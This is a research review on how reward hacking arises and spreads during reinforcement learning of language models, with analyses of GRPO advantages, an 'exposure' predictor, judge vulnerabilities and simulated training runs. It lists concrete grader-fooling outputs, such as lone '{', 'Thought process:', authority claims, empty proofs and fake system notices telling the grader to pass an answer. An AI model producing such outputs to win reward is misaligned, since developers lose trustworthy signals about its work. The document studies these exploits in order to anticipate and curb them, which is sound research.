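*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, moves from toy models toward measurement. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers tested it on several models and training pipelines. The framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

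Evidence that ordinary training produces reward-seekers is mixed. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, and did not find the increase in reward-seeking that the original experiment had found. This was a course project on one model family, and reward-seeking is a broader disposition than the use of a particular exploit, so the result is weak evidence about how fast a single exploit spreads.

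### Does GRPO resist hacking?

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that GRPO spread rare exploits more slowly than algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, even though it gives a lone success such a large advantage. They trained models that read both images and text, using groups of 8 rollouts and a deliberately bad reward. One exact refusal phrase earned 5 points, other answers containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned 1, and everything else lost 1 point, with a further penalty for length.

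A judge model classified 48–53% of the answers as hacks after training with GRPO and 67–68% after training with RLOO. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide the difference by the standard deviation. Yao and colleagues suggest that this division dilutes extreme rewards.

The derivation supports this explanation for their rewards but not for the usual ones. The table shows the advantage of a single exploit in a group of 8, ignoring the length penalty.

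| Rewards | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the exploit, 0 for the rest | 2.6 | 1 |
| 5 for the exploit, −1 for the rest | 2.6 | 6 |

When only one sample succeeds, its advantage equals the reward gap under RLOO but is always √7 (about 2.6) under GRPO. GRPO's division therefore weakens the exploit when the gap is larger than √7 and strengthens it when the gap is smaller. RLVR typically uses rewards of 0 and 1, so GRPO gives a lone exploit more weight than RLOO does. The finding is thus no reason to expect GRPO to resist exploits in a programming environment.

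Even in Yao and colleagues' own setting, the division is probably not the whole explanation. They also tested DAPO, a variant of GRPO that changes the loss and the clipping, and kept the other settings the same. DAPO's hacking rate was 67.2% in the smallest model, about the same as RLOO's, and 45.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model, lower than GRPO's. The KL penalty may also have contributed, because its coefficient was the same for GRPO and RLOO, which made it weaker relative to RLOO's larger advantages.

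## Exposure: predicting which exploit is found first

Before training can spread an exploit, the policy has to write it and the grader has to accept it. Exposure combines the two probabilities:

exposure = starting rate × acceptance rate × rollouts per step

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. It is close to zero if the policy almost never writes the exploit or the grader almost never rewards it. One judge accepted "{", but the policy almost never wrote it, and xVerify almost always rejected the planted answers, so neither exploit spread.

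### Two competing exploits

Suppose a policy produces 256 rollouts per step and has two ways to fool a judge model. In 3% of its rollouts it writes only "The answer is correct", which the judge accepts half the time. In 1% it writes a lone colon, which the judge accepts 90% of the time. The table shows how long each exploit would take to collect 300 rewards if it kept appearing at its starting rate. Roughly that many rewards preceded onset with Lyu and colleagues' rigged judge.

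| Exploit | Starting rate | Acceptance rate | Exposure | Steps to 300 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is correct" | 3% | 50% | 3.8 | 78 |
| Lone colon | 1% | 90% | 2.3 | 130 |
| Lone colon, if twice as common | 2% | 90% | 4.6 | 65 |

The sentence collects rewards faster than the colon, so it should spread first, although someone who had tested only the judge would expect the colon to. If the policy wrote the colon twice as often, the colon would spread first even though it would still be less common than the sentence. The real waits would be shorter, because each reward makes the rewarded exploit slightly more common.

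### Judges that accept empty answers

Judge models do accept answers like these. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) noticed the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openers such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently accepted. The researchers then tested ten such answers on a range of judges. On a set of factual and commonsense questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 0.5%.

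How often a judge accepts a bad answer also depends on its prompt. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted single punctuation marks 35–50% of the time on those questions. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the same model accepted similar answers to mathematics problems only 0.4% of the time. That paper's prompt left out the question and told the judge to reject nonsensical answers, which probably explains much of the difference. Zhao and colleagues also found that leaving out the question made judges much harder to fool.

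Huang and colleagues trained policies against two judges: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Verifier, a version they had fine-tuned to check answers better. After about 450 iterations, the policy trained against the fine-tuned judge began to write a lone "{" or long strings of gibberish. The policy trained against the original judge never did this, even though that judge accepted symbols and gibberish in more than a fifth of tests. Huang and colleagues suggested that this policy wasn't strong enough to exploit the weakness, but they had tested only what the judges accepted and hadn't measured how often the policy wrote such answers.

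### Setting the starting rates by design

Lyu and colleagues tested whether measuring both rates before training would reveal which exploit spreads first. They used 13 patterns from Huang and colleagues and added the openers found by Zhao and colleagues. Besides "{", gibberish and "Thought process:", the patterns include:

- an authority claim, which says that the model's "advanced algorithms" have shown the answer to be correct
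- an empty proof, which says that the answer is correct and follows from certain theorems but names none
- a fake system notice, which tells the grader to return a positive verdict

They measured the acceptance rate by giving each judge one fixed example of every pattern on 471 mathematics problems. Fixing the example matters because acceptance rates vary within a pattern, with some examples differing from their pattern's average by as much as 67 percentage points.

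The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote any of these patterns, so they raised the starting rates through fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning can amplify hacks that make up only about 1% of the fine-tuning data. For their own fine-tuning data, they took 2,000 of the policy's correct answers and replaced some with exploits. To vary each pattern's frequency independently of how often judges accept it, they divided the 14 patterns at random into three groups and rotated three doses among them in a Latin square, an arrangement in which each dose appears once in every row and every column.

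| Starting policy | Group A (5 patterns) | Group B (5 patterns) | Group C (4 patterns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Each percentage is one pattern's share of the 2,000 examples. For example, "{" belongs to group C, so it appears in 80 of the first policy's examples and only 6 of the second's. A given judge accepts "{" equally often whichever policy writes it. If "{" spreads in one run but not in another with the same judge and problems, the difference must come from the starting policies or from chance.

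They also sorted 21,845 problems by how many times the original model solved each one in eight attempts. The hard set contained the problems it solved once or twice, and the easy set contained those it solved five to seven times.

There were 36 main runs, each with 300 steps of GRPO and 256 rollouts per step, in groups of 8. Twenty-four runs covered every combination of four judges, the three starting policies and the two sets. Another 9 used the same policies with three held-out judges, on the hard set only, to test whether the results carried over. The last 3 were control runs with nothing planted. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and the researchers recorded every pattern's exposure before training.

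### The highest exposure came first

An exploit spread in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted exploits with hard problems. In all 12, the exploit with the highest exposure reached onset first.

| Measure taken before training | Highest for the first exploit to spread | AUC in the 24 runs with the first four judges |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| Acceptance rate | 6 of 12 runs | 0.937 |
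| Starting rate | 2 of 12 runs | 0.847 |

The AUC tests a broader prediction, whether a pattern spreads at all. By that measure, the acceptance rate does nearly as well as exposure, mainly because most patterns are easy to rule out. A model cannot learn a pattern that the judge rejects almost every time. Choosing among the patterns that the judge does accept is harder, and predictions based on the acceptance rate were right only half the time. In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit to spread had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest starting rate.

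The judges' accuracy on honest answers did not help predict which judges were vulnerable. A judge can grade nearly every honest answer correctly and still accept "{" as a correct answer. Assuming that less accurate judges were more vulnerable gave an AUC of 0.379, worse than guessing.

The 12 runs began from only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Planting more examples seemed to make an exploit more likely to spread, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the ranking result. Of the 112 combinations of run and pattern at each dose, none spread at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%. A randomization test gave a p-value of 0.056, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

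Higher exposure also meant earlier onset. On logarithmic scales, the onset steps lie near a line with a slope of −1.03, so doubling the exposure roughly halves the time to onset. On this line, onset comes at about step 280 for an exposure of 1 and step 54 for an exposure of 5. Similarly, takeover time in the two-choice model of growth is inversely proportional to the starting rate. A simple explanation is that an exploit needs a roughly fixed number of rewards before it becomes common, although the observed number varied widely, from 234 to 804.

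In the main runs, no pattern spread if its exposure was below 1.92. Of the 21 runs with planted exploits and hard problems, 13 had at least one pattern above this level, and an exploit spread in 12 of those 13. The cutoff probably depends on run length, because a longer run gives a rarer exploit more time to spread.

These results may explain the puzzle of Huang and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against the fine-tuned judge and the original. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. On hard problems, exploits spread in all three runs with the fine-tuned judge but in only one with the original. That was the only run with the original judge in which a pattern's exposure reached 1.92. The original judge was therefore less exposed, but it could still be exploited. The same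 explanation may hold for the runs of Huang and colleagues, although they used a larger policy whose starting rates nobody measured.

### Patching one flaw

When developers notice an exploit, they can change the grader to reject it. Lyu and colleagues imitated this by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. Before each repeat, they recorded which exploit they expected to spread first under the new rule, and when. They chose runs in which exposure and acceptance rate led to different predictions.

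In two runs, blocking the pattern with the highest acceptance rate didn't change which exploit spread first. That pattern hadn't been the first to spread in the original runs. In the other two, blocking the exploit that had spread first led a different one to spread instead, only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

The predictions based on exposure were right in three of the four runs, and those based on acceptance rate were right in none. In the fourth run, the fake system notice had the highest exposure, but an authority claim, which ranked third, spread instead. The judge accepted the fake notice 30% of the time, but the judge accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so a fake notice did little better than an average answer and gained almost no advantage.

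Exposure leaves out this comparison with the average answer, so Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that multiplies an exploit's starting rate by its expected advantage in its group. This raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993. In all 12 main runs, the new score also gave the top rank to the exploit that spread first. It still got the fourth masked run wrong, where it ranked the authority claim second.

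### Two exploits at low doses

In the main runs, planted exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer's data would probably contain. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained six more starting policies with only two planted patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of the single factors would give different predictions about which exploit would spread first. In each cell of the table, the first value is for the exploit that spread first.

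| Competing exploits | Starting rates | Acceptance rates | Exposures | Predicted onset | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority claim, empty proof | 2.1%, 0.6% | 61%, 90% | 3.3, 1.4 | 82 | 60 |
| Authority claim, empty proof | 2.2%, 0.4% | 61%, 90% | 3.4, 0.9 | 81 | 50 |
| "{", "Thought process:" | 2.5%, 0.7% | 69%, 86% | 4.3, 1.5 | 62 | 40 |
| "{", "Thought process:" | 2.6%, 0.6% | 69%, 86% | 4.6, 1.2 | 59 | 40 |
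| Empty proof, fake system notice | 1.4%, 1.9% | 90%, 30% | 3.2, 1.4 | 84 | 60 |
| Empty proof, fake system notice | 1.6%, 2.0% | 90%, 30% | 3.7, 1.6 | 74 | 50 |

The exploit with the higher exposure spread first in all six runs. The acceptance rate would have predicted the wrong exploit in the first four runs, and the starting rate would have done so in the last two.

All six onsets came earlier than predicted, at 62–73% of the predicted step. They fell within the predicted windows, but these were wide, running from about half to nearly twice the predicted step. Exploits may grow faster when fewer of them compete for reward, though the runs don't establish this.

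In each case, the higher exposure was between 2.3 and 3.8 times the lower one, and the researchers trained only starting policies for which the prediction was statistically stable. They dropped an earlier pairing because its two measures didn't disagree reliably enough. The results therefore don't show how well exposure predicts which exploit is found first when the two exposures are nearly equal.

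### Why exploits spread only on hard problems

No exploit spread in any of the 12 runs on easy problems, although some patterns had exposures of up to 9.4, almost five times the level at which exploits began to spread on hard problems. The planted exploits fooled the judges equally often on both sets, but honest attempts succeeded more often on the easy problems.

Three of the first four judges were vulnerable, and in the first ten steps these three accepted 19–23% of all answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. If each answer in a group of eight has a 20% chance of a reward, an accepted exploit is the only rewarded answer about a fifth of the time, and more than half the time at most one other answer is rewarded. If the chance is 64%, the exploit is the only rewarded answer less than once in a thousand groups, and usually four or five others are rewarded too. GRPO gives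 more weight to rare successes, and Lyu and colleagues estimate that this made each accepted exploit's advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. Without dividing by the standard deviation, this ratio would fall to roughly two.

Training also discourages an exploit when the judge rejects it. An exploit that the judge accepts 63% of the time scores far higher than the average answer to a hard problem, but no higher than the average answer to an easy one, so training does not favour it on easy problems.

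This doesn't fully explain the easy runs. An exposure of 9.4 requires a pattern that the policy writes often and the judge accepts on most problems, so the pattern should have had some advantage even in those runs. Honest attempts probably improved quickly enough to remove that advantage, as they can crowd out a hack in Geodesic's toy model.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring about faulty graders. In its mathematical model of GRPO, wrong answers die out as long as the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, so grading errors slow learning without changing its outcome. The paper supports this with an experiment that trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards. On ordinary answers, the judges in the exploited runs comfortably met the condition of accepting correct answers more often than wrong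 ones.

Two of the model's assumptions explain the conflict. It assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted, but an exploit is a wrong answer that is unusually likely to be accepted. It also assumes that the policy can shift directly toward correct answers, though a real policy has little direct control over whether its answers are correct. On a hard problem, honest attempts succeed perhaps a fifth of the time, so an exploit only has to succeed more often than that.

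Harder tasks can also raise the starting rate. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five trained models on games with built-in flaws. It made Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses and the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks. In most model-game pairs, hacking increased with difficulty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes harder versions of its standard tasks, with the same flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited the flaws in the standard versions, but did in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases on the harder ones. Neither study trained the models further, so these increases come from what the models wrote rather than from how training rewarded it.

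Lyu and colleagues' hard and easy sets also had different mixes of sources. The gap in acceptance rates remained when they looked at problems from a single source, but they didn't train on single-source sets, so some of the effect could come from the kind of problems in each set rather than their difficulty.

### When another exploit takes over

The first exploit to spread does not always dominate at the end. In three of the four low-dose runs where the first exploit had the lower acceptance rate, the other exploit reached onset later (by 10, 20 and 130 steps respectively) and had replaced the first by step 300. These later exploits had starting exposures of 0.9 to 1.5, below the level any first exploit had needed.

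This happens because the average reward, which any exploit has to beat, rises as the first exploit spreads. For example, suppose the judge accepts authority claims 61% of the time and empty proofs 90% of the time. At the start, it accepts about 21% of all answers, so both exploits do much better than average, and the authority claim collects rewards faster because it is more common. Once authority claims fill most of each group, the average approaches 61%. Authority claims then have almost no advantage left, while an empty proof is still about 29 points above average.

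The rival exploit can take over only if the policy still produces it. In one of the two runs with this pair, the empty proof had disappeared from the sampled answers, and the authority claim remained dominant.

A second exploit reached onset in six of the 46 main, masked and low-dose runs. In all six, the judge accepted the second exploit more often than the first. Exposure therefore helps predict which exploit spreads first, while the acceptance rate matters more later, among the exploits that survive. A developer who checks a run only when hacking first appears may see a different exploit from the one the finished model uses.

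### Exploits that nobody planted

At the natural starting rates of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the 14 patterns would have had a combined exposure below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted them every time. That is about 70 times lower than the exposure of any exploit that spread first. Extending the fitted line that far gives a wait of more than 10,000 steps, but an extrapolation of this size is little more than a guess. The three 300-step control runs produced no onset.

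Other policies can find an exploit much sooner. The 7-billion-parameter policy of Huang and colleagues learned to write "{" after about 450 iterations with nothing planted. It began as a raw pretrained model, which may produce stray symbols and gibberish more often than a model already trained to follow instructions. A larger policy might also find exploits outside the 14 listed patterns, and nobody can calculate an exposure for those.

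Exposure is also more useful for comparing exploits within one run than for comparing runs. Deng and colleagues found that the same starting policy could reach onset at very different times under different training settings. Exploits in the same run share those settings, so the settings affect the order in which exploits are found less than they affect the timing.

Unlike a lone "{", some exploits can accompany a good answer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a judge that scored the quality of each answer and added a bonus for a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a blessing. Hacking appeared in six of their eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. They suspect it did not appear in the other two because the model wrote the feature too rarely.

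Onset generally came earlier when the feature had appeared more often in good answers during the first 60 steps. Self-praise was associated with poor answers and took more than 450 steps to reach onset on both sets of tasks. Blessings in medical answers were about equally common in good and poor answers and took 68 steps. A feature that tends to appear in good answers earns their reward as well as its own bonus, so it will grow faster than its exposure to the flaw alone would predict. The study has only six onsets and no published starting rates, so this effect can't be distinguished from differences in how often the model initially wrote each feature.

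Predicting from exposure also requires that the rewarded answers share something the policy can repeat. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined ordinary wrong programs that pass because a task has too few tests. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks with about three tests each, then checked the rewarded programs against roughly a hundred additional tests per task. Sixteen samples per task, taken before training, predicted fairly well which tasks would reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

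Over 400 steps, each run rewarded about 560 programs that failed the additional tests, which is within the range that preceded onset in the runs of Lyu and colleagues. Yet these programs' share of the rewards didn't grow, even in a continuation to 800 steps. About half of them were genuinely wrong, and the rest failed for reasons such as faulty additional tests. Of the 2,821 failing programs rewarded across five runs, about 2,680 were distinct. They were mostly unrelated mistakes, and reinforcing one did little to produce the next, so their total overstates the exposure of any single exploit.

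## Rollout count, group size and the order of prompts

Exposure depends on the total number of rollouts per step, which is the number of prompts (P) times the number of rollouts sampled for each prompt (the group size, G). A total of 256 could mean 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 4 prompts with 64 each. Exposure is the same in both cases, but an exploit can spread at different speeds. Many studies of "more rollouts" change the total and the group size together, which makes their results hard to interpret.

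### Group size at a fixed total

If an exploit's average rate over the prompts is p, a step contains P × G × p exploits on average. For a given total number of rollouts, the split between P and G doesn't change this average, but it does affect how the exploits cluster. The table again uses the uneven set of 1,000 prompts, in which ten prompts have an exploit rate of 10% and the rest never produce the exploit. Every row has 256 rollouts per step, which gives an average of 0.26 exploits per step.

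| Prompts × rollouts per prompt | Chance that a step contains an exploit | Average number of exploits in such a step |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 4 | 20% | 1.3 |
| 16 × 16 | 12% | 2.1 |
| 4 × 64 | 4% | 6.5 |

If every prompt had the same rate of 0.1%, the chance would be 23% in all three rows. Larger groups therefore delay discovery when a few prompts account for most of the exploits.

Larger groups also change how much a rewarded exploit counts. A lone success in a group of G has an advantage of √(G − 1) in standard GRPO, but 1 − 1/G in Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) compares the two. The table also includes a case in which honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, with the advantage averaged over the possible numbers of honest successes.

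| Group size | GRPO, problem never solved honestly | GRPO, problem solved 20% of the time | Dr. GRPO, problem never solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.94 |
| 32 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 0.97 |
| 64 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 0.98 |

Group size matters much more in the first column than in the other two, where it has very little effect. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, a large group nearly always contains some honest successes, and the exploit's advantage levels off at about 2.

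Adding prompts to each step shortens the wait for the first exploit and makes the updates less noisy, but it doesn't strengthen the average push toward the exploit unless the developer also raises the learning rate. With P prompts per step and G rollouts per prompt, GRPO averages the update over P × G rollouts, so the only exploit in a group contributes √(G − 1)/(P × G). If each rollout finds the exploit with probability p, a step has P × G × p such exploits on average. The expected push is then p√(G − 1), which doesn't depend on the number of prompts.

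### Simulating a run before training

Deng and colleagues ran the largest experiment on these settings, with 325 GRPO runs across 33 training recipes. Each recipe combined a starting policy, an order of prompts, a number of rollouts and settings such as the learning rate. The runs used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and produced more than 19.3 million rollouts. The test-overwriting environment was used in 305 runs, and the one with visible example tests in the other 20. Both environments gave 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 points for passing either the real tests or the flawed check.

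Because onset (here, the first step at which half of all rollouts are hacks) varies even between runs of the same recipe, Deng and colleagues set out to predict its distribution. Their simulator, SimHack, ignores the model's billions of parameters and tracks only each prompt's probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It works as follows:

1. Sampling from the real starting policy supplies the initial probabilities for every prompt. Where the sample contains no hacks, the simulator assumes a small positive probability.
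2. At each simulated step, the simulator takes the prompts that the recipe schedules and randomly draws how many of each prompt's rollouts are correct, hacks or neither.
3. It gives each rollout an advantage, as GRPO does.
4. It uses these advantages to change the probabilities for every prompt, including those that weren't in the step.

The simulator's learned values are used in the fourth step. For each prompt, it stores one list of numbers describing how strongly a hack there affects other prompts and another describing how strongly other prompts affect hacking there. It has similar lists for correct answers. To calculate one prompt's influence on another, the simulator multiplies the first prompt's outgoing list by the second's incoming list, number by number, and adds up the products. This requires learning far fewer numbers than a separate influence for each of the nearly one million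 pairs of prompts.

The simulator applies the resulting changes to log-odds. Suppose a prompt starts with 20% correct answers, 0.1% hacks and 79.9% other answers. If rewarded hacks elsewhere raise the log-odds of a hack relative to "other" by 1, the prompt's hacking rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.27%, even though the model hasn't trained on that prompt. One part of each change is added directly, and another depends on how far training has already moved the prompt. The simulator also smooths changes over several steps, as real optimisers do, and scales them with the learning rate.

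Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, which all used one random order of prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt. They then simulated each of eight recipes for the larger model 100 times and compared the results with real runs that they had not used to fit the simulator.

| Prediction from | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
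| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A simulator can estimate the median better than real runs here because five runs give a noisy estimate, while 100 simulations average out much of the randomness. The simulator also used less compute. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, whereas a single run of the larger model took about 49.

Both methods had an error of exactly zero for the recipe with a lower learning rate, which lowers their average errors. Without this recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%. A run that never reaches onset counts as reaching it at the last step, so the zeros probably mean that hacking had not taken over by the end of training in most real and simulated runs. The simulator also needs real runs from the same environment and the same pool of prompts, so it can't predict results in an environment where nobody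 has yet trained a model.

### More rollouts per prompt

Deng and colleagues found that hacking took over in fewer steps when the model produced more rollouts per prompt. They suggest that more rollouts make the model more likely to discover a rare hack, which training can then reinforce. But they kept 16 prompts per step in this comparison, so raising the group size from 16 to 64 also raised the total number of rollouts per step from 256 to 1,024.

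Faster discovery probably explains only part of the effect. At the 0.09% rate of exploit attempts that Wong and colleagues measured in a similar environment, four times as many rollouts would cut the average wait for the first exploit from about four steps to one. If only a tenth of those attempts earned a reward, the wait would fall from 43 steps to 11. That reduction is larger, but still well short of the 80 to 100 steps that hacking took to dominate in those runs. The extra rollouts would also double the advantage of a lone exploit on an unsolved problem, from 3.9 to 7.9, which would continue to speed up the growth of hacking after discovery.

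The simulator's design is consistent with this explanation. It averages each prompt's signal over that prompt's rollouts, so adding rollouts doesn't automatically make the update larger, yet the simulator still reproduced the earlier onset.

The comparison also depends on whether time is measured in steps or rollouts. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined ordinary training and found that doubling the batch at a fixed learning rate raised the number of samples needed to reach a performance target by 67%. Because each step used twice as many samples, the model reached the target in about 17% fewer steps. If hacking behaves similarly, a larger batch could bring onset earlier in steps but later in rollouts. Deng and colleagues used the same learning rate for 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per prompt, so the larger batches may account for some of their result.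 Separating the effects of batch size and group size would take a run with 4 prompts and 64 rollouts per prompt, to compare with the standard run of 16 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt.

### The order of prompts

Deng and colleagues tried the common approach of training on easy problems before harder ones, sorting the problems by how often the starting policy solved them. Hacking took over earlier than with many of the other orders. They suggest that when the hard problems are grouped late in training, correct answers are rare, so discovered hacks have little competition.

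The two-choice model of growth doesn't predict any such effect over a full pass. While an exploit is rare, each step lowers 1/p by an amount proportional to the reward gap on that step's prompts, so the total fall is the same whatever the order of the prompts. Order must therefore act through something the model leaves out, such as honest answers crowding out the exploit, or the policy ceasing to sample it at all.

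Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to look for safer prompt orders. They designed several by hand and selected four that the simulator predicted would delay hacking. They trained real models with those four and with four simpler orders: random, easy problems first, the most hack-prone problems first, and the most hack-prone problems last. Across the eight orders, the simulated and real onsets of hacking had a rank correlation of 0.79. Hacking began 96.6% later on average with the selected orders than with the simpler ones. The rate of correct answers without hacking, measured before onset, was also 4.7% higher in relative terms with the selected orders.

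These are large effects for a change that adds no data and fixes no flaws. But the 96.6% is relative to the average of four orders, including the easy-first order, which brought hacking forward, so it overstates the benefit if random order does better than that average. The selected orders also only delayed hacking, so they are useful to a developer who intends to stop training before it starts, but less useful for a much longer run.

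### How an exploit spreads between prompts

The fitted simulator also estimates how much a hack on each prompt encourages hacking on the others. Deng and colleagues ranked the prompts by this influence and printed an example answer for each of the top three, all from the environment with visible example tests. The first problem is to count the ways to colour a grid. The model's program returns the right answers for three grid sizes and 0 for everything else. The second program returns its input unchanged unless the input is 1, and the third reverses some text and joins it together. The last two programs apply simple rules rather than memorised answers, but neither solves the general problem.

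A single prompt could matter this much because rewarding a list of hard-coded answers also reinforces the habit of writing such lists. The list itself is useless on another problem, but the habit works wherever the example tests are visible. However, the ranking comes from the simulator's fitted numbers, and the effects of prompts that appear at similar times could be difficult to tell apart. Repeating a real run without the top-ranked prompts would test the ranking directly.

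These results seem to conflict with EleutherAI's suspicion that its Qwen 3 models learned to hack so slowly because they tend not to generalise hacking from one programming problem to another. Deng and colleagues also used Qwen 3 models, but hacking spread across hundreds of problems. The environments may explain the difference. EleutherAI's had 26 kinds of exploit, so a trick that worked on one problem usually failed on the next, and the model would have needed to learn a general habit of looking for flaws. In each of Deng and colleagues' environments, the same behaviour earned the reward on every problem.

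### When the starting rate predicts onset

Deng and colleagues saw late onsets at high starting rates. They contrast this with *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a series of small experiments by the AI company Prime Intellect in which the starting rate predicted onset fairly well.

Prime Intellect trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for including a particular word. Each run used a different word and lasted 100 steps, with 128 rollouts per step.

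| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The order is exactly as expected from the starting rates, but those rates are imprecise. All six are multiples of 1 in 640, which suggests that they come from 640 stories and that "Tuesday" appeared in only one of them. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%, so the experiment doesn't establish that "Tuesday" was really rarer than "copper" or "ocean".

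Prime Intellect concludes that training can amplify any exploit with a probability above zero, however rare. The experiment supports this only for exploits that appear repeatedly during training. At a constant rate of 0.16%, "Tuesday" would appear about 20 times in the run's 12,800 rollouts. A word with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would most likely never appear.

Rewarding one word also changed how often the model used words that earned nothing. In the "Tuesday" run, the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "river" by 10, apparently because the model had switched to a more adventurous kind of story in which a weekday fits. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such effect, since a forest story can easily include a copper key. This is another case of hitchhiking. A rare exploit can bring other changes with it if the model has to change its whole approach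 to use it.

Results from Prime Intellect's other experiments agree with those of Deng and colleagues. The rewarded word was always "silver", and the model also had to follow visible rules, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly five sentences. The runs used identical prompts and differed only in how the visible rules were scored, so the model initially used "silver" at the same rate in every run.

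| Scoring of the visible rules | Visible score during training | Steps until half of answers contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must follow every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | At the maximum from the start | 47 |
| Must follow any one rule | At the maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

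Onset varied by a factor of two even though the starting rate was the same. Repeated runs might narrow or widen this gap, but it has a plausible explanation. Only the hidden word separates good rollouts from bad ones when every answer gets about the same visible score, whereas a visible score that varies and can improve accounts for much of the difference between rollouts. Adding a rule against the letter "v", which rules out "silver", made the visible rules harder to satisfy and so made hacking easier for the same reason.

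Very easy tasks encouraged hacking here, although no exploit spread on easy problems in the runs of Lyu and colleagues. An empty answer that fools a judge replaces an honest answer and earns no more than a correct one, so the model gains little from it on a problem it can already solve. The word "silver", by contrast, earns a bonus on top of the visible score, even when the task is easy.

The table compares the three studies. Each one's conclusion about the starting rate follows largely from what it held fixed.

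| Study | What stayed the same | What changed | Relation to onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Base model, 32 prompts with 8 rollouts each, learning rate | Judge, planted exploits, difficulty of problems | Correlation with onset step of −0.84 for exposure and −0.51 for starting rate |
| Prime Intellect, forest stories | Model, task, rollouts per step, learning rate | Rewarded word | Commoner words spread sooner |
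| Deng and colleagues | Environment and pool of prompts | Policy, order, rollouts per prompt, learning rate | A higher starting rate sometimes went with a later onset |

In the forest experiment, the grader rewarded the word every time it appeared, so the starting rate was proportional to exposure. With the judges used by Lyu and colleagues, the two may not have been proportional. The starting rate gives no information about the settings that Deng and colleagues changed, which affect how fast an exploit grows after discovery. Two policies may also differ in more than their starting rates, including how well they solve the problems and how readily a hack carries over from one prompt to another.

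Starting rates can help a developer rank the exploits that a policy might learn in one planned run. To compare runs with different policies or settings, the developer also needs a model of the training process.

### Larger groups in training for reasoning

Developers have good reasons to enlarge groups, because a correct solution to a hard problem may be as rare as an exploit.

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose progress had stalled after 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt. Another 535 steps at the same group size raised its mathematics score from 61.7 to 62.0. With 512 rollouts per prompt, it reached 62.6 after 107 steps, which generated about as many samples as the 535 steps had, and it later reached 63.0. A larger group is less likely to be all correct or all wrong, so 62% of the samples were usable for training, compared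 with 41% before. As in the runs of Deng and colleagues, the total number of rollouts used in each step changed along with the group size. It rose eightfold, even though the number of prompts per step fell from 512 to 128.

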